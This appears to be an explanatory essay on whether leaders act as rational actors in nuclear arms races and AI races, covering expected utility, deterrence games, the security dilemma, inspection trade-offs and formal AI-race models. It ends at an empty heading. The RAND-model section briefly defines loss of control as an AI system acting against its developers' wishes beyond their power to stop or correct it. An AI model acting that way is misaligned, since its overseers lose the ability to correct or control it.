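# Can leaders be modelled as rational actors in arms races and AI races?

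## What it means to call a leader rational

A rational-actor model explains or predicts a decision by treating the decision-maker as choosing the best means to consistent goals, given its beliefs. Economists developed such models for consumers and firms. After the Second World War, American strategists applied them to the nuclear arms race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union each built weapons in response to the other. Researchers now use the same tools to study the competition between companies and governments to build more capable AI. In both fields, the models bear on whether rivals will accept restraint, which means deliberately developing a weapon or an AI system more slowly, less far or more safely than they could.

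Most of these models come from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the theory in a 1944 book. Amadae recounts in *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan* (2018) how authority over nuclear strategy passed, in the early Cold War, from experienced commanders to consultants who had mastered abstract decision theory.

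In ordinary speech, a rational leader is a sensible or sane one. In *Human Nature in Politics*, the political scientist Herbert Simon (1985) used the word in a narrower, technical sense, for behaviour that suits given goals in a given situation, even if those goals are monstrous. His example was Hitler, many of whose decisions were arguably rational if his goal of exterminating the Jews is taken as given.

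### Expected utility

Leaders seldom know what will follow from a choice. The standard rule for choosing anyway is to take the option with the highest expected utility: multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability, and add the results. For an option A with three possible outcomes,

EU(A) = P₁U₁ + P₂U₂ + P₃U₃

where each P is the probability of an outcome if the government chooses A, and each U is the value of that outcome. Suppose a government is deciding whether to speed up a weapons programme, and sees the choice like this:

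| Outcome | Value | Probability if it speeds up | Probability if it keeps its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gains a lead over its rival | 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| The two stay level | 6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The competition ends in a military crisis | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Speeding up is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 5.8. Keeping the pace is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.7 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 5.2, so the government speeds up.

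Small changes to the values or probabilities reverse the result. If staying level is worth 8 instead of 6, the outcomes keep the same order of preference, but keeping the pace now has the higher expected value, 6.6 against 6.4. With the original values, moving a tenth of the probability under speeding up from "lead" to "crisis" lowers the expected value of speeding up to 4.8, again below that of keeping the pace. An analyst who knows only that the government likes a lead best and a crisis least therefore cannot predict what it will do.

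The values measure how strongly the decision-maker prefers one outcome to another, and need not be selfish or monetary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* separates three uses of the theory: to advise people how to choose, to describe how they do choose, and to predict their choices without describing the thinking behind them. The theory's predictions fail for many real-life choices, and these failures helped give rise to prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

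The rule of maximising expected utility has critics even when it is offered only as advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges: outcomes of unlimited value, goods that can't be ranked on a common scale, probabilities too vague to express as a single number, and aversion to risk. Most of these apply to weapons decisions. For example, there is no series of past nuclear wars from which to estimate the 0.3 in the table. The political scientist Robert Jervis also noted in *Rational Deterrence* (1989) that maximising expected utility can mean accepting some chance of enormous loss. A leader who prefers a safer policy with lower expected utility is not obviously irrational.

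### Four assumptions

Modellers usually make four assumptions when they use a table like this one to predict what a real state will do: that goals are consistent, that beliefs follow the evidence, that the state acts as a single actor, and that the analyst can know the goals beforehand. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true.

Consistent goals require a complete ranking, so that of any two options the leader prefers one or is indifferent, and a transitive ranking, so that a leader who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. The ranking has to cover gambles too. In Amadae's example, a traveller with views on London, Singapore and Cairo must also be able to choose between Singapore for certain and a ticket offering a 20 per cent chance of London and an 80 per cent chance of Cairo. Now imagine a ruler who prefers a larger arsenal to a treaty, a treaty to a tax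 cut, and a tax cut to a larger arsenal. This ruler reads intelligence reports well, answers to nobody and announces every preference in public. There is still no best option to predict, because each one loses to another. (Changing one's mind is different. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out, preferences that differ between one date and another are not inconsistent at either.)

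A leader can reason correctly from mistaken beliefs. In the version of the theory that most modellers use, the probabilities are the actor's own, and there are no rules for how the actor arrives at them. A president with consistent, well-known goals and sole control over the decision may trust an old estimate that the rival has twice as many missiles, dismiss satellite photographs that contradict it, and order a crash programme. The order is still rational given the president's belief.

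A state is a unitary actor if it acts as a single chooser with a single set of goals, whatever its internal divisions. A government can lack a single set of goals even when each minister's preferences are consistent. For example, three ministers with equal votes have read the same accurate reports and declared their views. The first ranks speeding up first, then keeping the pace, then signing a treaty. The second ranks keeping the pace first, then the treaty, then speeding up. The third ranks the treaty first, then speeding up, then keeping the pace. By two votes to one, the cabinet prefers speeding up to keeping the pace, keeping the pace to the treaty, and the treaty to speeding up. Its decision therefore depends on the order in which someone puts the options to a vote.

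Finally, a government can be united, well informed and consistent, and still surprise an analyst who is wrong about its goals. If it wants prestige and the analyst thinks it wants safety, it may reject a treaty that the analyst expected it to sign. Jervis observed that an actor's values, beliefs and calculations come from outside the theory and can be found only through empirical research. Simon reached the same view from studies of elections. According to one well-known argument, winner-takes-all voting produces two-party systems because rational voters avoid wasting their votes on candidates who cannot win. That follows only if people vote to influence who wins. Someone who votes to express a preference is just as rational but behaves differently, so the prediction depends mostly on the added assumption about voters' goals.

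Deterrence is the use of threats to dissuade a rival from attacking. In *Rational Deterrence Theory*, Lebow and Stein (1989) found that theories of deterrence generally assume would-be attackers are instrumentally rational, eager for gains, willing to take risks, free of domestic constraints, and able to tell whether they are the challenger or the defender. They argued that such attackers are relatively uncommon in the empirical record, and that some leaders who did calculate as the theories expect still acted contrary to the predictions.

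### Rational actors facing each other

The weapons table represents the rival only as a set of probabilities. Game theory also models the rival's choices. Its central idea is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own. A simple deterrence game, adapted from *Deterrence theory* (Quackenbush 2010), has a challenger who may attack and a defender who decides beforehand how to respond. In each cell, the challenger's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

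| | Defender will concede | Defender will fight |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger holds back | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Challenger attacks | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

The game has two equilibria. In the first, the challenger attacks and the defender concedes, because fighting would leave the defender worse off and holding back would leave the challenger worse off. In the second, the challenger holds back because the defender has threatened to fight. Neither player gains by switching, but the defender would regret carrying out the threat. If game theorists exclude such empty threats, only the first equilibrium remains. If the defender would instead rather fight than concede, holding back becomes the only equilibrium outcome. Knowing that both players are rational is therefore not enough to predict what happens. Simon thought that game theory's major contribution to political science was to show how rarely a game has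 a stable solution that follows from rationality alone.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Government races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival shows restraint, racing gives the government a payoff of 4 instead of 3. If the rival races, racing gives it 2 instead of 1. The government therefore races however much it trusts the rival, and the rival reasons the same way. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each side with 2 when both could have had 3. Reassurances don't change this, so an agreement has to alter the payoffs, for example through verification (checking that the other party complies) backed by a penalty for cheating.

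In the stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Government races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each government believes the other will do. If the government thinks its rival will restrain with probability p, restraint is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is therefore the better choice when p is above one half. Evidence that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 can end the race, although the same evidence would have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma.

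The two games differ in whether a government would rather race alone or have both sides hold back. That preference depends on the government's goals, so two analysts who disagree about it will make opposite forecasts even if they agree that both leaders are perfectly rational.

### The "as if" defence and the charge of circularity

Defenders of these models can grant that no leader multiplies values by probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman argued that we should judge a theory by whether it predicts well enough for its purpose, even if its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, an expert billiard player shoots as if he had solved the equations of motion. Firms that stray far from maximising profit tend to fail, so the survivors behave as if they had calculated how to maximise it. By the same reasoning, governments that choose badly suffer in rivalry with other states, and those that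 last will act as if they had calculated.

In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) gave several arguments against this defence. Researchers can observe how people decide, so they need not judge a theory of decision only by its indirect results. Friedman had argued that the law of falling bodies works even though it ignores air resistance; Simon replied that it works where air resistance hardly matters, which is where the assumption is nearly true. A good fit with the data may also be weak evidence for a theory. Demand for a good generally falls as its price rises, and economists had treated this as evidence that consumers maximise utility, but many other decision rules produce the same pattern because a price change alters what people can afford. A similar mistake is possible with arms races, since two military budgets could rise together because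 both governments are calculating or, equally consistent with the data, because each copies the other's last increase out of habit.

Simon allowed that the classical theory might work in stable, competitive markets, but thought it weakest under uncertainty and where actors try to outguess one another. Rivals in an arms race face both conditions. Jervis doubted the comparison with skilled players because statesmen face far more complex problems, meet far fewer instances of each, and rarely get clear feedback. Selection does not guarantee good judgement either, since bad habits can survive where mistakes have mild consequences. These objections do not refute a model that has a record of successful prediction, and Achen and Snidal (1989), in *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, argued that comparative case studies of crises had not shown deterrence theory to fail. But the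 "as if" defence cannot substitute for a record of successful prediction.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer. If an analyst infers goals from behaviour, any act can look rational. When a government speeds up its programme, the analyst can say it wanted a lead, and if it had signed a treaty instead, the analyst could say it wanted to save money. Quackenbush, a defender of rational deterrence theory, comes close to conceding the point. Quackenbush counts leaders as instrumentally rational whenever they pick the option they prefer, however they decide and whatever their emotional state. Proving an act irrational would require showing that the leader deliberately chose against those preferences. Quackenbush thinks this is immensely difficult if not impossible, and so treats all actions as rational "by assumption".

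If no act could contradict the assumption that leaders are rational, the assumption predicts nothing by itself, though a model built on it may still make testable predictions. Quackenbush describes one such model, in which deterrence should hold better when only one of two states wants to change the status quo than when both do. The model therefore implies that settlements imposed by a victor should outlast negotiated ones, and Quackenbush reports strong support for this in data on past military disputes. The test was informative because the researchers specified the states' preferences before looking at the outcomes. A forecast about AI restraint likewise needs evidence of what each government wants, and that evidence must come from something other than the decision being forecast.

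### Rival accounts

Bounded rationality is Simon's term for reasoned choice under limits of time, information and attention. People can attend to only one or a very few things at once, so they search a small part of the possibilities and usually stop at an option that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. A government that would settle for anything worth at least 5 on the scale used earlier might look first at keeping its pace, find it acceptable at 5.2, and never examine the option worth 5.8. On this account, beliefs do not follow the evidence, because most of it never reaches the person deciding. The assumption of consistent goals is also weaker, because people may discover what they want only while working on a problem. Simon did not regard any of this as irrational, since people usually have reasons for what they do, and the researcher's job is to find them.

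Misperception is a false belief about a rival's capabilities, intentions or constraints, or about how one's own acts look to the rival. It too violates the assumption that beliefs follow the evidence, in this case because leaders misread what they see. They fit new information into their existing beliefs and perceive what they expect, according to a review of Jervis's work published by The Cove, an Australian Army website. In the stag hunt above, a leader who puts the chance of the rival's restraint at 0.4 when it is 0.7 will race, and the rival may take that as proof of hostility. The security dilemma makes such errors easy because arms bought for defence make a rival less safe and prompt it to arm in turn, so even a frightened state looks aggressive.

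In accounts based on domestic and bureaucratic politics, the state does not act as a single actor. Ministries, armed services, legislatures and companies want different things, and policy results from their bargaining and routines, as Graham Allison argued of the Cuban missile crisis. Each participant may still calculate carefully, but on behalf of an office or a career. Outsiders who overlook these divisions can miss opportunities. Jervis cites studies of the war between Japan and the United States in which both sides did so because neither saw the struggle between factions in the other's government.

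Ideology, meaning a settled doctrine about history, the nation or the enemy, mainly undermines the assumption that analysts can know a leader's goals in advance. An analyst who infers a state's goals from its borders and arsenal will miss a leader's desire to recover a lost province or prove a political system superior. Ideology can also lead leaders to believe things the evidence doesn't support. But it need not make their goals inconsistent, and an ideologue who has published their goals may be easier to predict than a pragmatist who hasn't.

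## Formal models of arms races and arms control

Game theorists have found several ways that two governments can end up in an arms race neither wants, even if both reason perfectly. Their models treat arming as a choice, whereas in Lewis Richardson's older equations each side's arms spending responds mechanically to the other's.

### Game theory at RAND

Much of the early work came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. Its staff had large ambitions for game theory, and *Game Theory* (Kahn and Mann, 1957) defined it as the study of any conflict situation. The RAND mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma, which analysts then used to represent both the arms race and the fear of surprise nuclear attack. RAND's social scientists resisted the mathematicians' quantitative approach. According to *Moral Choices Without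 Moral Language* (2021), the two groups built competing versions of a "Cold War Game" in the mid-1950s, and the quantitative approach came to dominate both at RAND and in universities.

If the choice of whether to launch a nuclear attack is a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, and waiting only gives the rival time to strike. Field (2014), in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur*, reports that John von Neumann favoured an immediate attack on the Soviet Union for this reason. Neither superpower attacked, and Field concludes that game theory offers little guidance when it assumes rational, self-interested players. Frank Zagare replied in *Explaining the Long Peace* that Field had attributed to von Neumann a view of the superpowers with no basis in fact, and that a consistent game-theoretic explanation of the peace exists. Rational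 players attack if they would rather win a nuclear war than avoid one, but they need not if they like peace best.

The economist Thomas Schelling was the best known of the nuclear strategists who used game theory. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two players who both prefer peace to any other outcome could still reason their way into war. He compared them to a householder with a gun who comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

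Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave an example in which peace is worth 1 to each side. A side that attacks alone gets 0.5 and its victim gets −0.5, and if both attack, both get 0. He then added a known probability that a side will attack even after deciding not to, through madness or a mistake. If that probability is 0.2 for each side and the other side has decided to hold back, deciding to hold back is worth 0.64 and attacking is worth 0.4, so neither side gains by choosing to attack.

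If the probability rises to 0.8 for one side only, its reliable rival expects −0.14 from holding back and 0.1 from attacking, so the rival attacks. The unreliable side would otherwise have held back, expecting 0.46 from that and 0.4 from attacking, but it foresees the attack and so attacks too. Schelling had expected mutual fear to multiply the danger gradually, but in this model the players hold back until the risk of an unintended attack passes a threshold, and then both attack.

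Schelling pointed out that this way of thinking can reverse the usual case for disarmament, because smaller arsenals can make a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose that a state needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack so that it can retaliate, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 400 missiles, an attacker would have to aim two at each target to leave only 100 survivors, which would take 800 missiles, twice as many as it has. If a treaty cuts both sides to 200, the attacker needs only one missile per target, and it has enough.

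### Schelling's doubts and Amadae's criticism

Schelling defended the assumption that leaders are rational as productive, without claiming that it was true. It let an analyst work out what a consistent player would do, which gave a benchmark for studying what real players did. He wrote that a theory built on conscious calculation and consistent values might turn out to be a good approximation of reality or a "caricature". He also denied that leaders vary along a single scale from rational to irrational. A leader may have contradictory values, calculate badly or fail to receive messages, and a government may behave erratically only because its members disagree. He thought the decision in a crisis could depend on who was in the room and which studies were ready.

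Being rational is not always an advantage. Someone who visibly cannot understand a threat, or cannot control his own actions, is hard to blackmail. Schelling held for decades that rational choice was a useful assumption but had limits. In 2005 he told an audience, "We can't do without rational choice", but added that researchers needed to study departures from it, according to Penn Today's *Let's be rational—or not* (2005).

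The political theorist S. M. Amadae criticises game theory more harshly, arguing that it reduced rationality to following rules that a machine could execute without understanding them, and that this affected nuclear policy. Once an enemy has attacked, retaliation serves no purpose, so a player in the model will not carry out the threat. Strategists who wanted credible threats therefore prepared to fight and win a nuclear war at every level, which Amadae considers immoral and senseless. Amadae exempts Schelling and Jervis from this criticism, because they knew the theory well but favoured deterrence and gradual reductions in arms.

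The criticism is strongest against game theory as advice. It does not settle whether the theory predicts what leaders do, and part of it depends on the payoffs that strategists chose. Amadae presents the fear of surprise attack as a prisoner's dilemma in which each superpower prefers victory to security, and observes that these are an aggressor's preferences. Schelling, however, used payoffs in which both sides prefer security.

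### The security dilemma and trust

States that want only security may still threaten each other by pursuing it. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping, and its foreign secretary argued that Germany had nothing similar to fear, because no naval victory could bring British troops to Berlin. But a fleet able to protect British trade could also seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever Britain intended.

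Jervis used the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma to work out when states can escape the problem. Restraint becomes more likely as the payoffs from mutual restraint and from restraint alone rise, and as the payoffs from mutual racing and from exploiting a trusting rival fall. He thought the fear of being exploited mattered most. In the stag hunt described earlier, restraint alone had a payoff of 1, and restraint was the better choice if the chance of the rival's restraint was above one half. If restraint alone would mean conquest, with a payoff of −4, that chance must be above six sevenths. For a state that is hard to conquer, with a payoff of 1.5, it need only be above one third. Large states with defensible borders can therefore wait when signs are ambiguous, while exposed states have to react.

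In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser restates Jervis's view that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. If a state can buy arms that are plainly useful only for defence, its rival has less reason to respond.

Some officials did rank outcomes much as a game theorist would. Jervis found a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the results if Britain alone built one, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. The reasoning about these three cases was sound, but it left out the possibility that neither country would build.

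The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not understand it. A government that believes its arms are obviously defensive will take a rival's alarm as evidence that the rival plans aggression. In 1949, when the US Senate was considering the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a country planning aggression had reason to fear it. Leaders can also make the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

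Even a leader who understands the dilemma cannot be sure what a rival wants. The political scientist Andrew Kydd formalised this problem of trust in papers published in 1997 and 2000. The original stag hunt illustrates the basic idea. Suppose the rival may be a security-seeker, which will hold back if it expects the same in return, or an expansionist, which will race whatever happens. A government that puts the probability of a security-seeker at 0.4 should race. If the rival is also a security-seeker with the same doubts, both states will race, even though each would have preferred mutual restraint and neither has misread the evidence.

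A gesture that expansionists are less willing to make than security-seekers can end such a race. Suppose nine in ten security-seekers would withdraw some troops from a border, but only three in ten expansionists would, because expansionists have more use for the troops. A government that sees the withdrawal should raise its estimate of the probability that its rival is a security-seeker from 0.4 to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.18), or two thirds, and restraint becomes the better choice. If expansionists would withdraw just as readily, the estimate stays at 0.4. A friendly speech therefore reassures less than a concession that an aggressor would be very reluctant to make.

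### Why rivals do not strike a bargain

War and arms races waste resources, so rivals should be able to find an agreement that leaves both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made their failure to do so a central puzzle in the study of war. Suppose that North and South dispute territory worth 100, that North would win a war with probability 0.6, and that fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to North and 30 to South, so both would be better off with any peaceful division that gives North between 50 and 70.

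Fearon's first answer is private information combined with a reason to lie. If North has a secret weapon, it may put its chance of victory at 0.8 while South still thinks 0.5. North will insist on at least 70, and South will concede no more than 60. North could announce the weapon, but it would make the same announcement if it had no weapon, and a demonstration might help South prepare a defence. This explanation works only if the two governments have different information. If they have the same evidence and one is overconfident, the bargain also fails, but the failure is no longer fully rational.

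Fearon's other answer is that states cannot bind themselves. Suppose that South is about to acquire weapons that will cut North's chance of victory to 0.2. South would like to promise never to demand better terms, but nothing will enforce that promise once South is stronger, and South will then concede at most 30. North may prefer to fight now, when war is worth 50, so the two governments can fail to agree even though both know all the facts.

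In the lecture *The Causes of War*, Branislav Slantchev adds stakes that the parties cannot divide and the cost of peace to the list of causes. If deterring a rival means paying for a large army indefinitely, war can be cheaper.

### Coe and Vaynman on inspection

The same puzzle applies to arming, which is far more common than war. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will secretly cheat on a treaty. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this incomplete because a state can prove its compliance by admitting inspectors. If inspectors would catch any violation at once, neither side needs to trust the other or have good intentions. A full explanation must also show why states refuse to admit them.

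In the model, two states, an arming state and a monitoring state, bargain repeatedly over something both want. The arming state can try to build new weapons. An attempt is costly and may fail, but success lets it demand better terms in every later round. The monitoring state cannot see an attempt directly, though it may detect one through spies or satellites. It can go to war, impose sanctions or build arms of its own, either beforehand or in response, but all of these are costly.

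The arming state also decides whether to open itself to inspection. Inspection raises the chance of detection, but inspectors may also learn other things, such as where bases are or how weak the army is. That knowledge improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict. Without a deal, the arming state keeps its sites closed. In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that it does so to avoid giving its rival an advantage, not to hide its arming, which both sides expect in any case.

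In a deal, the arming state refrains from building weapons and receives better terms in return. The deal must satisfy what Coe and Vaynman call a transparency requirement: the expected penalty for cheating must be at least as large as the expected gain. In simplified notation,

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − c

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ is the chance of detecting a failed attempt, and S is what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict. G is how much better off the arming state is if it succeeds than if the rival punishes it, and c is the cost of an attempt. The left side includes λ because a successful state reveals its new weapons to demand more.

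If there are inspections, the deal must also meet a security requirement. It must give the monitoring state at least what it could get by using what its inspectors have learned to attack, and the arming state at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors and arming openly. These two amounts together therefore cannot exceed the total value available.

In a simple example, a monitoring state and an arming state dispute a prize worth 100. Without inspection, a conflict would be worth 60 to the monitoring state and 20 to the arming state, and would destroy the remaining 20. An attempt to arm reduces the arming state's payoff by 1 and has a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, the arming state can count on 85. If the arming state expelled the inspectors and armed openly, it would expect 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 32.

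| | Spies and satellites only | Inspections that reveal little else | Inspections that expose military secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detecting a failed attempt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Value of conflict to monitoring state | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| Value of conflict to arming state | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Expected penalty for cheating | 8.8 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Expected gain from cheating | 12 | 13 | 15 |
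| Least that the two sides would accept together | does not apply | 65 + 32 = 97 | 75 + 32 = 107 |
| Is a deal possible? | No | Yes | No |

If a state is monitored only by spies and satellites, it gains by cheating on an arms control agreement. Two kinds of inspection would deter cheating, and they detect violations equally well, but one of them also reveals military secrets to the inspectors. With that kind, the smallest shares the two sides would accept add up to 107, and there is only 100 to divide, so they cannot reach an agreement. This is a version of Fearon's commitment problem, because the monitoring state cannot credibly promise to ignore the secrets it has learned.

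In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only cheating, however great the temptation to cheat. Perfect monitoring would let the rival respond to arming as soon as it would without a treaty, and both sides would save the cost of the race. The prospects for a deal therefore depend on how much else is near what inspectors need to see. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material with a ban on making bombs from it. Reactors and enrichment plants are few, large and often civilian. Bomb-making takes little space and could happen on many military bases, so inspectors would need access to all of them.

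### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It imposed sanctions, carried out limited strikes and finally invaded in 2003, largely to end Iraq's pursuit of these weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Both countries would have gained from a deal in which Iraq proved it had disarmed and the United States left Iraq alone.

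American intelligence could not supply the proof by itself. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the war, and it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections would have been enough, and these would have endangered Saddam. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him.

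Coe and Vaynman draw here on research by Gregory Koblentz. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to places connected with Saddam's safety. This is good evidence about motive because it comes from the decision-makers' own discussions. Koblentz found no support for the common belief that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons, and this evidence counts against it.

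The model fits the American side less well. In the model, each state knows everything about the other except whether it is secretly arming. But senior American officials largely failed to see how dangerous inspections were for Saddam, and took his resistance as a sign that he had weapons to hide. This misperception helped to bring about the war. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted any inspection and there would have been no war. This is less certain, since a government already trying to remove Saddam might have continued even after he proved he was disarmed.

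They find the same trade-off in Cold War arms control and in the failed attempts to limit air and land forces between the world wars. The interwar naval treaties avoided it because spies could monitor the building of large warships without inspections. The arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off may explain much less of that spending.

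### Hawks and domestic politics

Many historians and political scientists blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Hawkish legislators, generals and officials block treaties, or demand terms that the other side will never accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks can do this only because adequate inspection is usually dangerous. If a rival could safely open its bases, hawks who feared cheating would get the access they wanted and their objection would disappear. Coe and Vaynman add that officials who want military superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible.

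The reply works well against hawks whose real objection is cheating, but less well against people who benefit from the arms themselves. The people who run a shipyard or a missile command do not regard a larger budget as waste, and perfect inspection would not change their minds. Jervis noted in 1978 that cooperation becomes especially hard if a military-industrial complex makes arms valuable for their own sake. A model that treats each state as a single actor leaves out such groups, so it cannot show that they are unimportant.

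One of Coe and Vaynman's own cases supports the same conclusion. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the late 1980s partly because they had decided that their military's arguments for secrecy were mostly a cover for waste and incompetence. So for years the military had protected itself by making inspection look more dangerous to the Soviet Union than it was. The trade-off still affected the decision, but domestic politics had helped to create it.

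### From a possible mechanism to an actual one

Coe and Vaynman prove algebraically that two governments can reason without error and still fail to sign a treaty that would benefit both. An arms race is therefore not in itself evidence that leaders are irrational. But their proof cannot establish why a particular treaty failed. A government that refuses inspections may be hiding weapons, protecting its defences or sparing its generals embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which from the refusal alone.

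To tell these apart, a researcher needs to know what the leaders believed and discussed before they decided. The researcher also has to judge how dangerous inspection was without considering whether the parties signed, or the explanation will be circular. Iraq is a favourable case because the recordings survived and foreigners obtained them.

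## Game-theoretic models of the AI race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case against AI treaties in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that governments that understood advanced AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling months behind could mean permanent defeat. He thought cheating on a treaty would be too easy and each side would expect the other to cheat, so any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a close race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes this argument at length and rejects it.

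Aschenbrenner argues that a government gains by racing even if its rival holds back, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and that a government that cheated could win before its rival managed to respond. The second claim is harder to dismiss than the first, which holds in the formal models only if governments fear a catastrophe too little or if their own restraint would do little to prevent one.

### Early models

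Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early formal model of an AI race in 2016. In the model, each team has a level of capability and gives up some of it for safety. The team with the most left over wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. For example, a team with capability 0.8 that sets safety at 0.5 has 0.3 left. It loses to a team with capability 0.6 that sets safety at 0.2 and has 0.4 left. The winner's AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

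Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams could make the race more dangerous by learning about each other's capabilities, because close rivals cut safety to get ahead. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022 draft, published 2024), Emery, Park and Trager traced this result to the extreme assumption that any lead, however small, guarantees victory. If luck also matters, openness about capabilities is often safer, since teams that find they are far apart compete less. In their model, the race also becomes more dangerous if the losers' AI can cause disasters too, partly because each team then relies on the others' safety work.

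### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice between restraint and racing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the paper's one-round model, it is certain that one of two countries will build AGI. The country that builds it first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B.

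Each country either develops AI at a baseline pace or races, which means speeding up by spending less on reducing risk. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival races has a smaller chance, x. If either country races, both suffer a shared harm, c, which covers misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it.

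Suppose that A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3. If both countries hold back, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A country that races alone expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − c, or 7.6 − c. A country that holds back alone expects 4.4 − c, and if both race, each expects 6 − c.

| Shared cost | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 |
| c = 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 |

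When c is 1, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (6.6 rather than 6) or races (5 rather than 3.4), so both countries race and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, a country that races against a restrained rival gets 4.6 instead of 6, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual racing is also stable, which makes the game a stag hunt. Racing alone raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which here is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and racing dominates whenever c is lower than that.

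If its rival races, a country never does better by holding back, however large c is. The rival has already imposed c on both countries, so joining in improves a country's chances without adding to the danger. This result assumes that two racing countries create no more risk than one, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that changing this assumption could change the game. For example, if a second racer added a further loss of 2, a country would gain 1.6 and lose 2 by joining the race, so restraint would be better even against a racing rival.

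They also assume that both governments see the risk in the same way. If one government believes c is 3 and the other believes it is 1, the less worried government will race whatever its rival does. If the more worried government knows this, it will race too, because it expects a payoff of 3 from racing and 1.4 from holding back.

Two worried governments can also end up racing if neither knows what the other believes. Kydd formalised this problem of trust. Each government should hold back only if it thinks the probability that the other will hold back is above 1.6/c. If both put c at 3, that threshold is 53 per cent. A government that put c at 16 would hold back even if it saw only a 15 per cent chance that its rival would do the same.

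Repeating the game can make restraint possible even when c is low. In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and collect some returns from AI in the meantime. They can agree to hold back until one of them races, and to race in every round after that. Suppose that c is 1 and a round without AGI gives each country 1 if both hold back and 0.5 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 1.5. Mutual restraint is stable if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below about 59 per cent. Above that, the countries expect too few further rounds for the threat of retaliation to deter racing. The threat also works only if each country can see whether the other is racing.

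### A prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt?

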